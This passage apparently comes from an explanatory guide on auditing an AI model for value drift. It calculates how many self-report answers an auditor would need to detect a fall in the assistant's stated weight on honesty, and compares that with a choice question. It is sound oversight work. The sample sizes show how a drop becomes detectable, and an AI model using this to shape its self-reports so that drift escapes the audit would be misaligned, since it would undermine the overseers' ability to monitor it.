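If self-report did follow the weights, it could reveal drift with relatively few answers. Suppose the assistant's stated share for honesty varies from one answer to the next with a standard deviation of 5 points. *Statistical primer* gives a formula for comparing averages, by which an auditor would need 2 × 5² × 7.85 / (change in the average)² answers from each version. If the average stated share fell by the full 8 points, the auditor would need about 7 answers, compared with 23 for the best choice question. If it fell by only 4 points, the auditor would need about 25. If it didn't change at all, collecting more answers wouldn't reveal the drift.
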